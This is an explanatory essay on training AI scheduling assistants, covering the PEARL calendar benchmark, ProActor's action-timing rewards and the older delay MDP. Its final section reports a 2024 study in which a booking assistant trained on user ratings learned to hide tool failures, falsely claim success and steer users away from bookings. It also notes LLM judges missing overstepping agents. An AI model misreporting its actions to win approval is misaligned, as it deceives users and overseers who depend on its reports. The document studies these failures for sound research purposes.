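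In one example, a PhD student has five events at around 2:30 pm. The correct choice is an eight-minute equipment check, because a badly calibrated instrument could spoil his experiments. He has to decline a planning meeting that includes his supervisor, a session on a data script, the weekly reading group and a CV workshop. In a real laboratory, he would go to both the equipment check, which ends at 2:40, and the reading group, which starts at 2:38, and arrive two minutes late. The model answer's explanation also suggests moving the script session to 2:45. That would be sensible for an assistant, but the agent has no action for it and gets no credit for the idea.

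The clashes are also fixed in advance, and the history shows the user's correct choices instead of the agent's own, so a wrong choice doesn't change the calendar the agent sees in later rounds. For example, if the agent wrongly declines the supervisor's meeting in March, the supervisor is no more irritated in April. Friday's model did include later effects of the agent's choices.

### Models that did not learn from a year of decisions

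Each round has five events, so choosing at random would be wrong 80% of the time. GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B-Think, an open model that reasons before answering, were each wrong 35% of the time. Gemini-2.5-flash was wrong 38% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 65%. OLMo3-7B-Instruct, a small model, was wrong every time. That is worse than guessing, so it probably failed to produce valid answers, which count as errors.

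The models improved little over the year. *PEARL* compares error rates in the first quarter of the decisions with those in the last. GPT-5's error rate fell by about 9% of its starting value and Qwen3-30B-Think's by 16%, while the rates of several other models rose slightly. Showing the models more of the user's past decisions didn't reliably help.

None of these models is newer than 2025, so the scores don't show what current ones can do. Scheduling tests can go out of date quickly. According to *BenchAgents* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview had already saturated the scheduling part of an earlier test, NATURAL PLAN, where most problems involved two people and a single day. But that test only required finding a time when everyone was free, and a model that does this perfectly may still fail to predict which meeting its user would rather miss.

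### Notes on the user, and a reward for keeping them

The trained agent has an external memory called the Strategy Hub. It holds up to ten notes about the user's priorities, each at most 350 characters, and is empty when the agent starts with a new user. The agent can read or rewrite the notes before deciding. For example, a note might be that this user puts equipment problems ahead of routine meetings. A user can easily read these notes, unlike a language model's weights, and a developer could let the user correct them.

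Four rewards apply in each round:

| Reward | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 1 if the software can read the answer | Fixed |
| Correct decision | 1 if the agent accepts the right event | Fixed |
| Ranking | 1 if the right event is ranked first, falling to 0 if it is last | Rises from near 0 to 0.5 |
| Memory use | 1 if the agent makes valid use of the notes | Falls from near 0.5 to 0 |

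The two changing weights depend on the round. In round *t* of *N*, ranking has a weight of 0.5 × *t*/*N* and memory use has a weight of 0.5 × (1 − *t*/*N*). The agent has little information about the user in early rounds, so the reward encourages it to take notes. In later rounds, it should have enough information to rank the events well.

Suppose the two fixed weights are both 1. In round 5 of 20, an agent that uses its notes but ranks the right event second out of five scores

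1 + 0 + 0.125 × 0.75 + 0.375 × 1 ≈ 1.47

An agent that chooses correctly and uses its notes scores 2.5. In round 20, the same two agents score about 1.38 and 2.5, and using the notes no longer adds directly to the score.

The memory reward doesn't measure whether a note is useful, so the agent has an incentive to write useful notes only because training also credits each round with the rewards from later rounds. If a note from round 3 leads to better decisions in rounds 4 to 20, the attempt that included it gets a higher total. The training method compares attempts at the same round, since a total that covers 18 rounds isn't comparable with one that covers two.

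### How far the errors fell

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared four versions of it:

| Version | Average error rate | Fall in errors from the first quarter to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45% | −3% (errors rose) |
| Untrained, with the memory | 41% | 5% |
| Trained to imitate correct answers | 27% | 33% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning, with the memory | 12% | 76% |

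Over 104 decisions, mistakes fell from about 47 to about 12. *PEARL* reports this as a 55% improvement over the strongest baseline, the version trained to imitate correct answers. After only around 40 GPU hours of training, a small model made far fewer mistakes on this test than GPT-5 did without training for the task.

It's harder to say which part of the method was responsible. The memory did little for an untrained model, but the version trained to imitate correct answers had no memory, so the best version differs from it in both memory and training method. The comparison includes no version trained by reinforcement learning without the memory. It also includes no version with a single reward removed, so the results don't show whether the changing weights helped.

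The researchers generated 40 users in four organisations, pooled their calendars and split them at random into training and validation sets. If calendars built from the same role's rules ended up in both sets, the model could have learned in training what laboratory heads, for example, usually put first, instead of working it out for each new user. This may explain part of the drop to 27% from imitation, but it can't easily explain why the best version's errors fell by three-quarters over a year, which does look like learning about the user.

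That learning depends on the agent seeing the correct choice after every round. A real user would have to notice a mistake and correct it, and might instead go to the wrong meeting. *PEARL* also acknowledges that real choices depend on things a calendar doesn't show, such as tiredness, stress or not being in the mood for meetings. It presents the benchmark as a controlled abstraction, not a system ready for use.

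### Learning when to act

An assistant can choose the right meeting but act too early or too late. In *ProActor* (May 2026), Ding, He and colleagues trained a language model on when to act. The paper is about "task scheduling", but the tasks are software actions during a conversation, such as opening a customer's account, rather than meetings.

After each turn of the conversation, the agent lists the actions that may be needed, fills in the details it has and gives each action a status such as pending or ready. The two datasets contain 7,042 customer-support conversations and 968 conversations between mortgage officers and their clients.

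An action often has no single right moment, so the training data needs a range of acceptable turns for each one. Another language model produced these ranges after reading the whole conversation. When the researchers hid later turns from this model, it missed 45.5% of the occasions when support staff opened an account, compared with 1.3% when it could see the whole conversation. The trained agent never sees later turns, so some labels may require it to act on information that nobody could have known yet.

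For the customer-support data, Ding and colleagues compared the ranges with what the staff had done and kept only the roughly 70% of conversations where the two agreed well. The mortgage data had no record of actions, so they couldn't run the same check.

Ding and colleagues score timing as the share of proposed actions that come no later than the end of the acceptable range. If the range for an action is turns 8 to 12, proposing it at turn 12 counts as timely and so does proposing it at turn 3. A separate fault rate covers actions marked ready without support from the labels. One of their rewards combines the two with a measure of how well the proposed actions and details match the labels:

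reward = match with the labels + 0.05 × timing − 0.01 × fault rate

The weights are set by hand, as they were for Friday. Here timing counts five times as much as faults. That may be reasonable for opening an account, since an unneeded account does no harm, but an assistant that moves meetings would need very different weights.

Their two most successful rewards use a language model as a judge. It compares several responses to the same turn and scores each from 0 to 1, with instructions to favour early, correct actions and penalise false alarms and missed opportunities. One reward uses only the judge's score, while the other starts with the match to the labels and gradually adds the judge's score, with a weight of up to 0.3.

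### Earlier actions, and more false alarms

The results on customer-support conversations include an overall index, which combines several measures of timing and of agreement with the labels:

| Model | Overall index | Timing | Fault rate | Share of actions marked ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained, with reasoning | 0.62 | 0.18 | 3.1% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 0.63 | 0.21 | 4.8% | 31% |
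| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with the judge alone | 0.73 | 0.23 | 7.1% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with the judge and labels | 0.68 | 0.25 | 10.9% | 52% |

The trained models have the best overall scores and the best timing. They also mark almost twice as many actions ready as the untrained model does, and a larger share of those actions are faulty. If the total number of proposed actions stayed about the same, the model trained with the judge alone made roughly four or five times as many faulty proposals as the untrained model. The index partly hides this because it counts a higher share of ready actions as an improvement in itself.

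The trained models did less well on the mortgage conversations. Gemini-2.5-flash with reasoning came first with 0.73, followed by two versions of Claude Sonnet 4. The model trained with the judge and labels was fourth with 0.62, and the one trained with the judge alone was seventh with 0.56. The index is relative to the other systems in each comparison, so scores on the two sets of conversations aren't directly comparable. These results don't support a general claim that training on timing beats a larger untrained model, and the larger models tested are no longer recent.

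Training by imitation worked poorly on customer support, where it gave Qwen2.5-14B an index of 0.17, far below the untrained version with reasoning. In the calendar test, imitation had cut errors from 45% to 27%. The results probably differ because each calendar clash has one correct answer, while a support agent can open an account at any of several turns. A model that imitates one chosen turn learns to treat the others as wrong.

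A timing reward seems like a good way to teach an assistant when to ask questions, since an answer can lose much of its value as work goes on. Ding and colleagues instead prompted untrained models to suggest clarifying questions, and defined a score for how closely these resembled the questions the human professional had asked at the same point. They reported such extra scores only for untrained models, and none of the training rewards they describe has a term for questions. Resemblance is also a weak test, because a question can be worded exactly as a professional would word it and still interrupt somebody for an answer that changes nothing.

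### Trained agents beside the delay MDP

The delay MDP, Friday's model of a single late meeting, is more than 20 years older than either of these agents. It still covers several things that they leave out:

| | Delay MDP | *PEARL* | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What to do about a meeting the user may miss | Which clashing invitation to accept | When a software action is ready |
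| Asking the user | Available, with a penalty | Not available | Not scored in training |
| Buying time | Up to three delays | Not available | An action can stay pending |
| Costs to other people | Waiting and rescheduling | No separate term | No separate term |
| Source of the reward | Weights set by the designers | Rules for each role, checked by annotators | A language model's labels, a judge and hand-set weights |
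| Real users | Ten members of the research group | None | Recorded conversations, but nobody used the agent |

The trained agents are better at identifying what a meeting or conversation is about, which Friday could hardly do. But an agent rewarded for matching labelled choices learns only about the choices that the labels cover.

Asking is the clearest case. Suppose an agent is 60% sure which of two meetings its user would prefer. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, asking costs 1, and the user has a 60% chance of answering in time. Guessing is worth 6. Asking, then guessing if no answer comes, is worth

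−1 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.4

With these numbers, the agent should ask unless it is more than 83% sure. The agent in *PEARL* has to guess, however unsure it is. Adding "ask the user" to its list of actions would not fix this, because no example in the data is labeled "ask". Every question would score zero for correctness, while a guess would score 0.6 on average, so the agent would learn never to ask.

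Rewards based on labels also don't reflect how bad a mistake is. Suppose five clashing meetings are worth 10, 9, 2, 1 and 0 to the user. One agent accepts the meeting worth 9 and another accepts the meeting worth 0, and both rank the best meeting second. They get the same reward, although the first agent's choice is worth 1 less than the best meeting and the second agent's is worth 10 less. The early tests of Friday's decision trees had the same weakness.

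The agent can take account of effects on other people only through the rules that produced the labels. A rule that managers should look after their staff may lead the agent to keep a one-to-one meeting. But the reward has no term for the colleague who turns up to a meeting the agent has declined, so the agent can't weigh one person's wasted half hour against another's.

A developer could train an assistant to make these decisions using a simulated user who sometimes fails to reply, simulated colleagues who lose patience, and a reward that subtracts a penalty for each question and each minute of waiting. The assistant could then learn a policy much like Friday's that also takes the meeting's title into account. But the developer would still have to decide how often the simulated user replies and how much the colleagues mind waiting. These are the same transition probabilities and reward weights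 that the delay MDP needs. A mistake in them would be harder to find than in the MDP, because it would affect the trained model's behaviour without appearing as a number anyone could look up.

### When the reward is the user's approval

Labels are expensive and incomplete, so a developer might prefer to train the assistant on users' ratings, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of this kind of training on tasks that included a booking assistant.

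The assistant, a small language model named Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tried to make a booking such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error. The user could see the conversation but not the tool, so they would learn of the failure only if the assistant mentioned it. A second copy of the model played the user and rated the replies. It tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The researchers trained the assistant on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process.

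Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to avoid mentioning the error. Often it claimed the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather at the destination. At other times it acted as if it hadn't tried to book yet and asked for more details. This last habit matters for any assistant judged partly on whether it asks questions, because the assistant here used questions to hide a failure.

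The false claims arose because users gave their ratings before they found out the truth. A user who hears that a flight is booked is pleased at once, whether or not it is. A calendar assistant trained in the same way could say that it had moved a meeting to 3:15 when the change had failed. The user would approve, and the six attendees would still arrive at 3:00.

Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from learning to claim success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change after training, even in models that behaved badly in the researchers' other tasks. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved worse after training on approval.

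These 2024 results come from simulated users and models that are now old, so they don't show how often a current assistant would mislead people. A real traveller might also wait for a confirmation email before giving a thumbs up. But the cause doesn't depend on the model's age, because a false report of success can earn a higher reward than a true report of failure if users rate what they are told and can't see what was done.

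The calendar test in *PEARL* avoids this problem because the correct answers are set before the agent responds. A language model judge is more vulnerable to it. The judge used by Ding and colleagues reads the agent's explanation as well as its proposed action, so an agent might score higher by explaining itself more persuasively. They repeated a small training run with three different judges and found differences of at most 7%, so the result doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but the same kind of persuasion could still work on all three. In simulated tests by Oh and colleagues, language models judging trust barely detected when an agent had overstepped.

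A calendar records whether a meeting has moved, so the developer of a calendar assistant can base the reward on that record and penalise any report that contradicts it. The record also shows which requests never led to a change, which would help reveal an assistant that talks users out of difficult requests. But the record doesn't show whether a change was a good idea. A user may give a thumbs up to a delay that saved them from being late, even though five colleagues had to rearrange their afternoons and were never asked to rate it.
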